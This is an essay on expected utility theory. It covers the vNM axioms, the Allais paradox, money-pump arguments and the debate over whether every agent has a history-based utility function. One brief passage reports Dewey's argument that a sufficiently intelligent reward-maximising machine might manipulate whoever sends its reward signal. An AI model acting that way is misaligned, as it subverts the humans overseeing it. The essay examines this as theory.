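# Can Every Agent Be Given a Utility Function? What Expected Utility Theory Must Rule Out

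## What expected utility theory says and which preferences it excludes

Expected utility theory is an account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For each option, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results, then picks the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is the choice of suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are.

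A trader pays a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. He ends up where he started, three pennies poorer, and would willingly repeat the trades. If expected utility theory rules out any agent, it should rule him out. But his behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact course of trading he follows and 0 to every other. A function like this can be constructed for any agent, so it is not obvious which agents the theory rules out. Whether the construction matters depends on details of the theory that the phrase "maximise expected utility" leaves out.

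The earliest versions of the theory did not have this problem. Buchak's *Decision Theory* begins the history with Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Pascal valued each player's position at its expected winnings in money. By that rule, a person should be indifferent between keeping her last dollar and staking it on an even chance of two dollars, even if losing it means going without food. Daniel Bernoulli responded in 1738 by replacing money with the utility of a person's total wealth, which he took to grow with the logarithm of wealth, so that each further dollar adds less. Both men defined value independently of the agent's choices, so anyone who chooses the option with the smaller expectation breaks the rule.

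The modern theory instead starts from the agent's preferences and derives the utilities from them. Buchak distinguishes two instructions that the word "maximise" can cover. The first is to maximise the expectation of the utility function you are given. The second is to have preferences that maximise the expectation of some utility function. The axioms below are equivalent only to the second instruction, which is also the one the trader seems to satisfy so easily.

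### The axioms and the theorem

An outcome is what the agent ends up with, described in as much detail as the theory needs. A lottery assigns outcomes probabilities that sum to 1, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery that gives it probability 1. Preferences are comparisons between lotteries. L ≽ M means that the agent regards L as at least as good as M, and L ≻ M means that it regards L as strictly better. The agent is indifferent between L and M when both L ≽ M and M ≽ L. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.

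John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, published the first axioms of this kind in the 1940s. Later authors tidied them into four:

- Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
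- Independence: for any N, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, states independence in this two-way form, and both directions are needed. An agent choosing among lotteries over apples and bananas might rank a certain apple last and be indifferent among all lotteries that offer any chance of a banana. This agent obeys the other three axioms and the left-to-right half of independence, but no utility function fits its preferences, because expected utility would have to rise with the chance of a banana. The right-to-left half rules this agent out because the agent treats an even chance of an apple or a banana as no worse than a certain banana, which would require it to treat a certain apple as no worse than a certain banana, and it does not.

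The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that, over a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that L ≽ M exactly when L has at least as high an expected utility as M, where

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

and pᵢ is the probability that L gives to outcome Oᵢ. Results of this type go by the name of representation theorems, since they show that preferences of a certain shape can be represented as the maximising of something. Preferences that conform to the axioms are coherent.

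The proof builds the function by hand. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order from worst to best. Give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, for each outcome in between there is some gamble between the best and the worst that the agent finds exactly as good, and the chance of the best in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then permits replacing every outcome inside a lottery by its matching gamble. What remains is a single gamble between best and worst, and the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the best a higher chance. That chance is the expected utility. (The last step also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery one gets by multiplying the probabilities through. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries and warns that some agents may be unable or unwilling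 to make the identification.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. Amsterdam could equally be set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. The two scales are related in the same way as Celsius and Fahrenheit. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore reflect the agent's preferences, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and comparisons between different people's numbers are not meaningful.

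In von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, each lottery specifies the probabilities of its outcomes. Leonard Savage, a statistician, removed that assumption in 1954. In his theory, a state is a way the world might be, which the agent does not control, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. If the agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they fix both a probability function P over states and a utility function u over outcomes, and the agent ranks each act f by U(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s)), summing over the states s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, illustrates the sum with an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella means staying dry but encumbered, with utility 5 in either state, while leaving it means getting wet (0) or walking dry and free (10). Taking it scores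 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella would score 4.4 and taking it only 4, so an ordering of outcomes is not enough to settle a choice under uncertainty.

### How much the axioms exclude

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem implies that an agent lacks a utility function over a given set of outcomes exactly when its preferences violate at least one of the four axioms. For transitivity, one can count the cases.

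Suppose there are three options and the agent strictly prefers one option in every pair. There are three pairs with two possible preferences each, which makes 8 patterns. Six of them are the six possible rankings of the options. The other two are cycles. One is our trader's pattern of preferring apple to banana, banana to cherry, and cherry to apple, and the other is its reverse. With more options, the share of patterns that the theory permits falls quickly.

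| Options | Patterns of strict preference | Transitive patterns | Share permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |

With ten options, about one in ten million possible patterns of preference is transitive. Knowing that an agent's preferences over a fixed set of ten options are transitive therefore gives us a lot of information about the agent. These figures don't estimate how often people's preferences are intransitive, because people don't form preferences by tossing coins.

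Philosophers disagree about whether the theory should exclude all the preferences it does. The hardest case for transitivity is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, from 1990. A man wears a device with a dial numbered from 0 to 1,000. Each time he turns it up a notch, he receives $10,000 and an added electric shock too slight to notice, and he can never turn it back. At every setting below 1,000 he prefers to go up one more notch, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000, where the pain is unbearable. Each preference looks sensible on its own, but together they form a cycle of 1,001 options.

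Violations of completeness are milder. The same encyclopedia entry describes Jane, an electrician who has never thought about becoming a singer or an astronaut. She prefers neither career to the other, but she isn't indifferent either. If she were, a $100 bonus for singing would make her prefer it, and it doesn't. Jane could add the missing preference later and become coherent without giving up any she now holds, whereas the self-torturer would have to abandon at least one of his. Many decision theorists therefore require only that an agent's preferences can be extended to a complete and coherent set. What completeness excludes also depends on what one takes a preference to be. Some theorists identify preference with choice, and on their view completeness excludes nothing, because an agent that must choose will always choose something.

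Many people would say that they wouldn't accept any chance of death, however tiny, for $10. Continuity excludes this preference. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

### The Allais choices

Independence has caused the most trouble of the axioms, because of a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais put forward in 1952. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs; the usual version now has 1 million and 5 million. The agent chooses between lotteries A and B and then, separately, between C and D. A draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the outcome of each lottery.

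| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | 5 million | nothing | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | 5 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain, while B carries a small risk of winning nothing. Many of the same people choose D over C because they will most likely win nothing either way, and a prize five times as large seems worth giving up one ticket in a hundred.

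Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of the three sums. Choosing A over B requires

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing D over C requires

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two results contradict each other, however quickly extra money loses value and however much the agent dreads getting nothing, so long as each sum has the same utility wherever it appears. Of the four possible pairs of strict preferences, expected utility theory allows two: A with C, and B with D.

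The contradiction alone shows only that someone who chooses A and D cannot satisfy all the axioms. Mongin traces the violation to independence. Let K be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Each of the four lotteries can then be split into a part with probability 0.11 and a part with probability 0.89. The 0.89 part is 1 million in A and B, and nothing in C and D. The 0.11 part is 1 million for certain in A and C, and K in B and D. By independence, the shared 0.89 part should not affect the comparison within each pair, so preferring A to B means preferring 1 million to K, and preferring D to C means preferring K to 1 million.

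Economists later treated the example mainly as experimental evidence that people do not maximise expected utility. Mongin argues that Allais was instead making a point about rational choice, and that he thought very prudent people would knowingly choose A and D. Savage answered that such people are making a mistake. Buchak (2013) counts their choices as rational by adding to the theory a parameter for the agent's attitude to risk, with expected utility maximisation as one of several settings. Another defence of these choices keeps the theory but describes the prizes in more detail, so that getting nothing after passing up a certain million is a different outcome from getting nothing after a long shot.

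### The money pump

We still need a reason to count breaking an axiom as a failing. The best-known attempt to give one is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together leave it with less than it started with. For example, the fruit trader prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry and an apple to a banana, and would pay more than a penny for each swap. A dealer with the right fruit can therefore charge him a penny per swap until he runs out of pennies.

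Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this argument has a gap. The trader loses because he treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that he knows all three offers in advance and, for simplicity, that only the final swap costs a penny. He can then reason backwards from the last offer, where he would pay the penny to swap the banana for an apple. Accepting the middle offer would therefore leave him with an apple less a penny, and he prefers to keep the cherry. So he takes the cherry, turns down the banana, and pays nothing, ending up with a fruit he prefers to the one he brought.

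Gustafsson repairs the argument by putting the charge first. The trader starts with an apple, and the dealer offers to let him keep it and end all dealings for a penny. If he refuses, the dealer will offer him a banana for the apple, and if he refuses that too, a cherry for the apple. The dealings end when he accepts an offer or refuses the last one. The trader again reasons backwards. He would accept the cherry at the last stage, so refusing the banana would leave him with a cherry. He prefers the banana, so he would accept it at the middle stage. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave him with a banana, and he prefers the apple even after paying a penny, so he pays. Yet he knew throughout that he could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that with more stages the trader can end up paying more than a million dollars.

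The argument does not depend on anyone actually meeting such a dealer. Gustafsson bases it on two premises about rationality. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. The second is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation. Someone who denies the second premise can say that the exploited agent was merely unlucky in the dealer they met. On Buchak's related reading, the pump exposes an internal inconsistency, since the agent accepts the trades one at a time but rejects the same trades as a package. Gustafsson thinks that arguments of this form succeed for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only come close for continuity.

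### Judging, predicting, interpreting

People use expected utility theory for quite different purposes, and an example from Thoma's *Decision Theory* helps distinguish them. A woman is deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. The year has a utility of 200 for her if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying in her home town has a utility of 100 either way. She thinks the boat is equally likely to be seaworthy or not. Going therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so she should go.

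A friend who knows these figures can use them to judge her decision, and would fault her if she stayed at home. This judgement applies even if she didn't do the calculation herself. Thoma notes that the theory might be a good standard for assessing decisions but a poor method for making them, if people who try to calculate do worse than people who follow rules of thumb.

An economist with the same figures can predict that she will go. When the theory is used this way, it is judged by what people actually do, and its record is mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, doubts about its accuracy as a description of choice arose in the mid-twentieth century, and a series of experiments in psychology and economics has added to them since the mid-1960s.

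A stranger who knows none of the figures may see her cast off and try to work out what she believes and wants by assuming that she maximises expected utility and reasoning backwards from her act. If the stranger learned the three utilities, he or she could infer from her departure that she gives the boat at least a 4/9 chance of being sound, because below that staying would have higher expected utility. Frank Ramsey devised a method of this sort in 1926 to measure degrees of belief, and the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis later made it part of a general account of understanding other people. The method allows for some lapses. In Buchak's example, a man gets up at seven to run on most days but occasionally sleeps through the alarm. We say that he prefers to exercise in the morning, and we treat the missed days as slips.

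People who use the theory for different purposes therefore respond differently to evidence against it. Buchak observes that when people make the Allais choices, theorists who want to predict behaviour have mostly kept the outcomes as sums of money and given up expected utility maximisation. Those who want to interpret behaviour have kept maximisation and often looked for a richer description of the outcomes.

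### The fixed list of outcomes

That second response is available because each exclusion above depended on a given list of outcomes. The trader's preferences formed a cycle because the apple he gave up and the apple he got back counted as the same outcome. The Allais inequalities contradicted each other because "nothing" had the same utility in every lottery that contained it. The axioms do not specify what goes on the list. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and the trader, for example, might care about more than which fruit he has.

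Suppose that the trader cares about what he turned down. Then an apple chosen over a banana is a different outcome from an apple chosen over a cherry, and likewise for the other fruits, so there are six outcomes instead of three. He still faces only three choices (apple or banana, banana or cherry, cherry or apple), but no outcome appears in more than one of them. Some ranking of the six outcomes therefore agrees with whatever he picks, and all 8 patterns of choice are permitted, up from 6. The money pump also fails, since the trader can say that he prefers paying a penny and having an apple to having a banana, except when he could have kept the apple for free. Gustafsson concludes that if agents may divide outcomes without limit, any sequence of choices is compatible with the axioms.

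## The case that every agent has a utility function

Splitting three fruits into six outcomes was enough to make any three choices coherent. We can keep splitting until each outcome is a complete history, the whole sequence of an agent's observations and actions. Different behaviour then always leads to a different outcome, and a utility function can give each history any number. Some people conclude that every agent has a utility function, and they offer a short proof.

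Daniel Dewey, an AI researcher, wrote the proof and included it in an early draft of *Learning What to Value* (2011). The draft was online by 25 April 2011, when Tim Tyler, who writes about machine intelligence, posted its abstract to a newsgroup under the same title. The version in that year's conference proceedings omits the proof, perhaps because Dewey had to cut four pages before publication.

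Dewey's draft compares designs for a very intelligent machine. One design, the reward maximiser, acts to receive as much reward as possible, where reward is a signal that reaches it from outside along with its other observations. Dewey argued that such a machine, if intelligent enough, might manipulate whoever sends the signal. Another design, which he called the O-maximiser, has its own utility function that scores whole histories, and it picks the action with the highest expected score. Dewey came to the proof while looking for behaviour characteristic of O-maximisers too. He reported that he couldn't show any, because every agent can be written as an O-maximiser.

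### Dewey's proof

Time runs in steps. At step k the agent takes an action yₖ and then receives an observation xₖ. Let hₖ stand for everything that has happened before step k. Dewey treats an agent as a function A that turns the history so far into the next action:

yₖ = A(hₖ).

A function like this, which gives the agent's next action after each possible history, is called a policy. It can describe an agent that learns, holds grudges or changes its mind, because each action can depend on anything that happened before it.

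Now define a utility function on complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if yₙ = A(hₙ) at every step n, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

If the agent always follows A, every action in its history matches A regardless of what it observes, so the history has utility 1. The agent's expected utility is therefore 1, whatever probabilities it gives to the observations. No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy can do better. A policy that departs from A at a point it has some chance of reaching does worse, because every history that contains the departure has utility 0. The agent therefore maximises the expected value of U, its history-matching utility function, and any other agent that does so must behave in the same way.

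Suppose the dealer makes the fruit trader three offers. The trader starts with an apple, and each time the dealer offers him the next fruit in his cycle for a penny. He can answer yes or no to each offer, so there are eight possible histories. His policy is to say yes every time, so U assigns 1 to yes-yes-yes and 0 to the other seven. Refusing any offer guarantees him a utility of 0, and accepting all three gives him 1, so he maximizes U by accepting each one. He ends up with an apple, three pennies fewer and the highest utility available. If he had refused every offer and kept his apple and his pennies, his utility would have been 0.

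The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem still holds. The trader has no utility function over the three fruits, but he has one over the eight histories. He prefers whichever lottery makes yes-yes-yes more likely, and that ranking satisfies all four axioms.

People often care about how a result came about, so valuing histories is not just a device to make the proof work. A chess player who wants to win without cheating cares about the moves as well as the final position. Utility functions over histories also appear in the theory Dewey drew on, which centres on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Laurent Orseau, for example, has described knowledge-seeking agents that explore because they value surprise, and how surprising an observation is depends on what came before it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a general class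 of utility functions in this setting that includes Orseau's agents as special cases, and shows how to define the best policy by expected utility. A defender of Dewey's proof can say that it uses the same kind of outcome as this research.

The history-matching function has a gap, because it scores every continuation 0 once the agent departs from its own policy. Suppose the trader refuses the first cherry by a slip of the tongue. His policy might be to accept the later offers anyway, but his utility is now 0 whether he accepts them or not. He still counts as maximising U, but only because any choice he made from then on would count.

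### Paying the agent at each step

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave a version in 2018 that closes this gap. His function pays out at every step:

U(hₖ, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after hₖ, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum of these amounts. The trader gets 3 for accepting all three offers. If he refuses the first by mistake, he can still get 2 by accepting the others, so following his policy still gives him the highest total available.

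Shah did not claim the idea as new. He pointed to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues use a similar construction to argue that a suitable reward function exists for any behaviour a user might want from a machine. They take H to be the set of histories in which the machine behaves as its user intends. If H contains at least one history, a reward of 1 for histories in H and 0 for all others favours exactly the intended behaviour.

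One of that paper's co-authors noticed a difference between the two constructions, which is that Shah's formula fails if the agent's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose an agent's policy is to switch itself off at step one, but to carry on for nine more steps if it fails to. If it switches off, it gets 1 and the history ends. If it stays on, it gets nothing for step one and then 1 for each of the next nine steps. An agent that maximised this total would stay on, so the function does not fit the agent it was built from.

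The co-author's remedy was to give no reward from the first departure onwards. Dewey's all-or-nothing function also gives the right answer, because the history in which the agent stays on contains a departure and scores 0. But both remedies bring back the gap after a slip. Subtracting 1 for each departure from the policy, and giving no reward for following it, avoids both problems. Staying on longer then brings no extra reward, and after a slip the agent still does best by returning to its policy.

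| Rule for scoring a history | Switches off at step one | Stays on, then follows its policy for nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each matching step | 1 | 9 |
| 1 if every step matches, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 for each departure | 0 | −1 |

Shah accepted the correction and replied that he had been assuming an infinite horizon, meaning that the agent never stops and so can't gain extra steps by disobeying. The rewards still have to shrink over time, because an endless series of ones has an infinite total even if one is missing. If each reward is nine-tenths of the one before, an agent that always follows its policy receives a total of 10, and one that departs only at the first step receives 9.

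The mistake was in one formula and does not undermine the claim that some utility function fits every agent. Shah used that claim to argue that coherence alone does not show that an AI system has goals. People who dispute his conclusion have mostly not disputed the claim. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, calls his argument technically sound but objects that it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates the claim with the example of a creature that only twitches, and notes that others had made the observation before Shah.

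### Agents that randomise

Dewey's function A returns a single action for each history. Leike and colleagues define a policy more broadly, as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, so their definition includes agents that randomize. Fitting an informative utility function to these agents is harder.

Suppose the trader accepts a cherry with probability p and otherwise refuses. His expected utility is

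p × EU(accept) + (1 − p) × EU(refuse).

If a trader randomises between accepting and refusing, his expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of the two options, so it can't be higher than the larger of them. For instance, if accepting has a utility of 1 and refusing has a utility of 0, tossing a fair coin has an expected utility of 0.5, and he would do better to accept. A trader who maximises expected utility will therefore randomise only if the two options have equal utility.

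We can extend Dewey's construction to satisfy this condition by assigning 1 to each history that contains only actions the agent had some chance of taking, and 0 to the rest. The agent is then certain to score 1, but so is any other agent that takes only those actions, however often it takes each one. A trader who accepts nine offers in ten and a trader who accepts one in ten maximise the same function. It gives accepting and refusing the same value, so it can't be used to predict how often either trader will accept. For a robot that might make any movement at any moment, the function assigns 1 to every history, so every agent maximises it.

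Counting the coin as part of what the agent observes can avoid the difficulty. If the trader looks at the coin and accepts on heads, his action again depends only on his history, and Dewey's proof applies. The utility function then determines his answer to each toss, though the tosses remain unpredictable. This works when the randomness comes from a coin or some other device, but not when the choice is random in itself, because there is then nothing to add to the history before he chooses.

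Shah suggested a different answer when people asked him about a robot whose motors run on random numbers. If the robot breaks down, he said, it must have been maximising a function that gave 1 to breaking down at that exact moment. One can always find such a function in hindsight, but it fits only what a randomising agent did and not the agent's policy, which did not maximise the function's expected value. Suppose the robot makes ten random movements, each equally likely to be left or right, and the function gives 1 to the sequence it made and 0 to any other. The robot had one chance in 1,024 of producing that sequence, so its expected utility was 1/1,024. A robot that set out to make those ten movements would have had an expected utility of 1.

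### What Tyler thinks the construction is good for

Tyler has defended the construction more persistently than anyone. He had already published what he considered essentially the same proof, and he welcomed Dewey's draft because he could refer people to it if they doubted that utility functions could describe human beings. His claim covers computable agents, those whose responses a computer program could in principle reproduce, and he thinks human beings are among them.

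Tyler's own construction is a wrapper around a model of the agent. At each moment the wrapper lists the actions open to the agent and runs the model to find out which one the agent would take. The wrapper gives that action utility 1 and the others utility 0, then performs the action with the highest utility. Because it compares only the actions available at that moment, it has no later utilities to add up and so avoids the problem with switching off.

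The wrapper also proves less than Dewey's version. It assigns utilities to actions without predicting their outcomes. Tyler granted that this shows the agent to be a utility maximiser, but not an *expected* utility maximiser. He believed that the stronger description also fits humans, but admitted that he had no equally neat demonstration of it. He also didn't intend "utility" to imply the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Dewey's version does satisfy those axioms, because it ranks lotteries over histories by their expected utility.

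Tyler claims that utility functions are useful because they let us describe different agents, such as a person and a machine, in the same terms. He compares them to Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that can run any program. One can describe an ordinary computer without mentioning Turing machines, but computer scientists still find it useful to have a single abstraction that covers every case. Tyler says that people mostly talk about utility functions when they want to compare people with machines. He adds that the language comes naturally for many agents, because companies and many artificial systems already represent something like utility internally, as do animal brains to some extent.

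Opponents complained that utility-based models of people would be hopelessly complicated. Tyler replied that the wrapper is short, so a utility-based model need not be much longer than the shortest model of any other kind. One opponent compared this to praising a new file format for being only a few bytes larger than the old one while storing the same information. The comparison seems fair up to a point. Tyler addresses the complaint about complexity but gives no reason to prefer a utility-based model for a particular agent.

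The construction also guarantees that some utility function over histories will always fit. Suppose an economist tries to explain a shopper's purchases with a utility function over goods and finds that none fits. She need not conclude that the shopper has no utility function. She can consider richer outcomes, such as goods together with the order in which the shopper bought them, and she knows in advance that some function will fit if she makes the outcomes rich enough. But the same guarantee holds for every shopper, so it is unclear whether it should reassure her.

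The guarantee has a more practical use for engineers. Leike and colleagues want to learn a reward function from a user's feedback and then train a machine to maximise it. This plan would fail if no reward function could produce the intended behaviour, but their argument from H rules that out. The argument does not show that anyone could find the right function, so they separately assume that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough.

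Dewey and Tyler disagreed about whether reward maximisers have the same flexibility. Tyler thought a suitable reward function and false memories of earlier training could make a reward maximiser produce any finite sequence of actions that didn't destroy it. Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, offered a formula meant to turn any O-maximiser into a reward maximiser by setting its final reward equal to its expected utility. Dewey replied that a reward has to come from the environment, so one can't define it to equal whatever the proof requires. On his view, the proof depends on letting the theorist write the utility function freely.

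### Fitting an agent and explaining it

The proof shows that every agent whose next action depends only on its history has a utility function that fits its behavior. People who use utility functions usually also want to claim that a particular function explains what a particular agent does.

Suppose a surveyor's report cuts the chance that the woman's boat is seaworthy from 0.5 to 0.25. Sailing now has an expected utility of 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 20 = 65, against 100 for staying at home, so a friend who knows her utilities can predict that she will stay. If she sails anyway, the friend has got something wrong. Her history-matching function allows no such prediction, because the friend would already have to know whether she would stay at home after a bad report to know whether the function gives staying 1 or 0. This is why Richard Kennaway, Tyler's most persistent critic, calls such functions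 labels stuck on after the decision.

We also can't use the function to learn what she believes. The stranger who knew her three utilities could infer from her departure how confident in the boat she must at least have been. He can infer nothing about her confidence from the history-matching function, because following her policy scores 1 whatever happens to the boat, so the function would fit her just as well if she were sure the boat would sink.

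Constructing Dewey's function also requires knowing the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, and an observer sees only part of that policy. Suppose an observer has watched the fruit trader make his three swaps. A function that assigns 1 to every swap fits them, and so does one that assigns 1 whenever he takes the fruit he prefers of the two on offer. If the dealer now offers him a banana for his apple, he should accept under the first function, because it is another swap, and refuse under the second, because he prefers apples to bananas. The observer can wait to see what he does, or choose between the functions on other grounds, such as simplicity. Dewey's proof doesn't help with the choice, because it would supply a fitting function whether the trader accepted or refused.

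## The case that a theory of rationality must be able to find fault

Richard Kennaway saw no merit in a utility function that would have fitted the trader whatever he did. In online exchanges during 2011 and 2012, he called such a function the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. One opponent suggested that a man who sneezed might have had a strong preference for sneezing at 3:15:03 pm on 8 October 2011. Kennaway answered that you might as well say a rock has a utility of 1 for lying there and 0 for leaping into the air.

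He made several charges against the function, and they are not equally good.

### Whether the function predicts anything

Kennaway compared the function to a universal theory of physics that assigns "true" to whatever happens and "false" to whatever does not. The comparison suits the claim that an agent has *some* utility function over histories, since no behaviour could count against that claim. It suits a particular function less well, because anyone who had the fruit trader's history-matching function before the dealer arrived could predict all three of his answers. However, nobody could write that function down without already knowing the answers.

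His opponent's partial reply was to consider every function that fits the behaviour so far and give more weight to the simpler ones. Suppose the dealer makes ten offers and the trader has accepted the first nine. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten answers, each with its own history-matching function. The first nine answers eliminate all but two of these functions, which differ only on the tenth answer. If we began by treating all 1,024 as equally likely, the probability of a yes is still one half, as it was before he answered anything. If we favour functions with short descriptions, we expect him to accept, because a function that adds a point for every yes is simpler to describe than one that favours nine yeses followed by a no.

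A critic asked for a proof that sharpshooter functions would not dominate even under this weighting. The opponent instead observed that people mostly act for purposes others can understand, so the simplest functions that fit them will tend to describe those purposes. That seems right about people, but it concedes most of what Kennaway wanted, because the prediction comes from the weighting and a fact about human beings, and the guarantee that some function fits adds nothing to it.

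### Labels after the fact

Kennaway also complained that the theorist attaches the utilities after seeing what the agent does. This can't be a fault in itself, because von Neumann and Morgenstern also start from preferences and work back to utilities. In the holiday example, Bangkok's utility of 3/4 came from the traveller's indifference between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff.

Bangkok's utility, once measured, has consequences for choices we have not yet looked at. For example, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has a utility of 3/8, so the traveller should prefer it to a lottery that offers a 1/3 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. If the traveller chooses the other way, either we measured Bangkok wrongly or the traveller's preferences break an axiom. The history-matching function has no such consequences, because each of its entries records what the agent does in one situation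 and implies nothing about any other.

Kennaway raised a related objection to Tyler's wrapper, arguing that the program has settled on its action before any utility appears, so assigning utilities and picking the highest are irrelevant steps. A defender replied that without those steps the program would not be a utility maximiser and the proof would fail. Both were right, because the program does assign utilities and pick the highest, but the utilities don't affect which action it picks.

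In an ordinary case like the umbrella example, changing the utilities can change the choice. If we raise the utility of getting wet from 0 to 6, leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6 against 5 for taking it, so the agent should now leave it. We can't change the wrapper's choice this way, because it resets its utilities to match whatever action the model selects.

### Utilities of 0 and 1

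Kennaway's most technical objection was that the sharpshooter function is not a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. He argued that their utilities fill an interval of the number line, so no function that takes only the values 0 and 1 can satisfy the axioms.

This confuses the utilities of outcomes with the expected utilities of lotteries. For a tennis player who cares only about whether she wins, winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0. A lottery that gives her a 37% chance of winning has an expected utility of 0.37, and every number between 0 and 1 is the expected utility of some lottery. Her preference for better chances also satisfies independence, because mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them gives her the better chance. A function that assigns 0 or 1 to each history extends to lotteries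 over histories in the same way.

Kennaway denied that it does, and his reason is better than the conclusion he drew from it. When someone enters a real-world lottery, her decision to enter and the draw become part of the history, and the sharpshooter function assigns 0 or 1 to that whole history. The expected utility formula still holds, but independence no longer constrains anything the agent could do.

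Independence applies to pairs of lotteries that have a part in common, such as the 89% chance of 1 million in Allais's A and B. If outcomes are histories, however, a million won by choosing A is a different outcome from a million won by choosing B. The four lotteries now have eight outcomes between them where they used to have three, and no outcome appears in more than one lottery. Choosing A over B requires

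u(1 from A) > 0.10 u(5 from B) + 0.89 u(1 from B) + 0.01 u(0 from B),

and choosing D over C requires

0.10 u(5 from D) + 0.90 u(0 from D) > 0.11 u(1 from C) + 0.89 u(0 from C).

The original derivation subtracted 0.89 u(1) from both sides of the first inequality. We can't do that any more, because the two sides no longer contain the same u(1). The two inequalities also have no terms in common, so they can't contradict each other. If every outcome of A and D has a utility of 1, and every outcome of B and C has a utility of 0, both inequalities reduce to 1 > 0. Similar assignments fit the other three patterns of choice.

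In effect, we can now set each lottery's number independently of the others. Transitivity still rules out some preferences, because one number per lottery produces a ranking, and an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A remains incoherent. But a complete history also includes the offers the agent turned down. Once we count those, A chosen over B is a different outcome from A chosen over C, and transitivity permits every pattern of choice among the three lotteries, as it did with the six fruit outcomes.

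The axiom still applies to some lotteries over the eight outcomes, such as an even chance of "a million won by choosing A" or "nothing won by choosing D". But nobody could run that lottery, because whoever entered it would have chosen neither A nor D.

### Dreier on what the theory asks of anyone

James Dreier raised a more general worry about the instruction to maximise before any of these exchanges. His *Rational preference* (1996) starts from the observation that decision theory has plenty of theorems but no agreed interpretation. Someone who wants to predict the stock market might let "utility" mean monetary profit, which would make the theory empirical. Dreier asks what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to be a theory of practical rationality, that is, of how an agent ought to choose.

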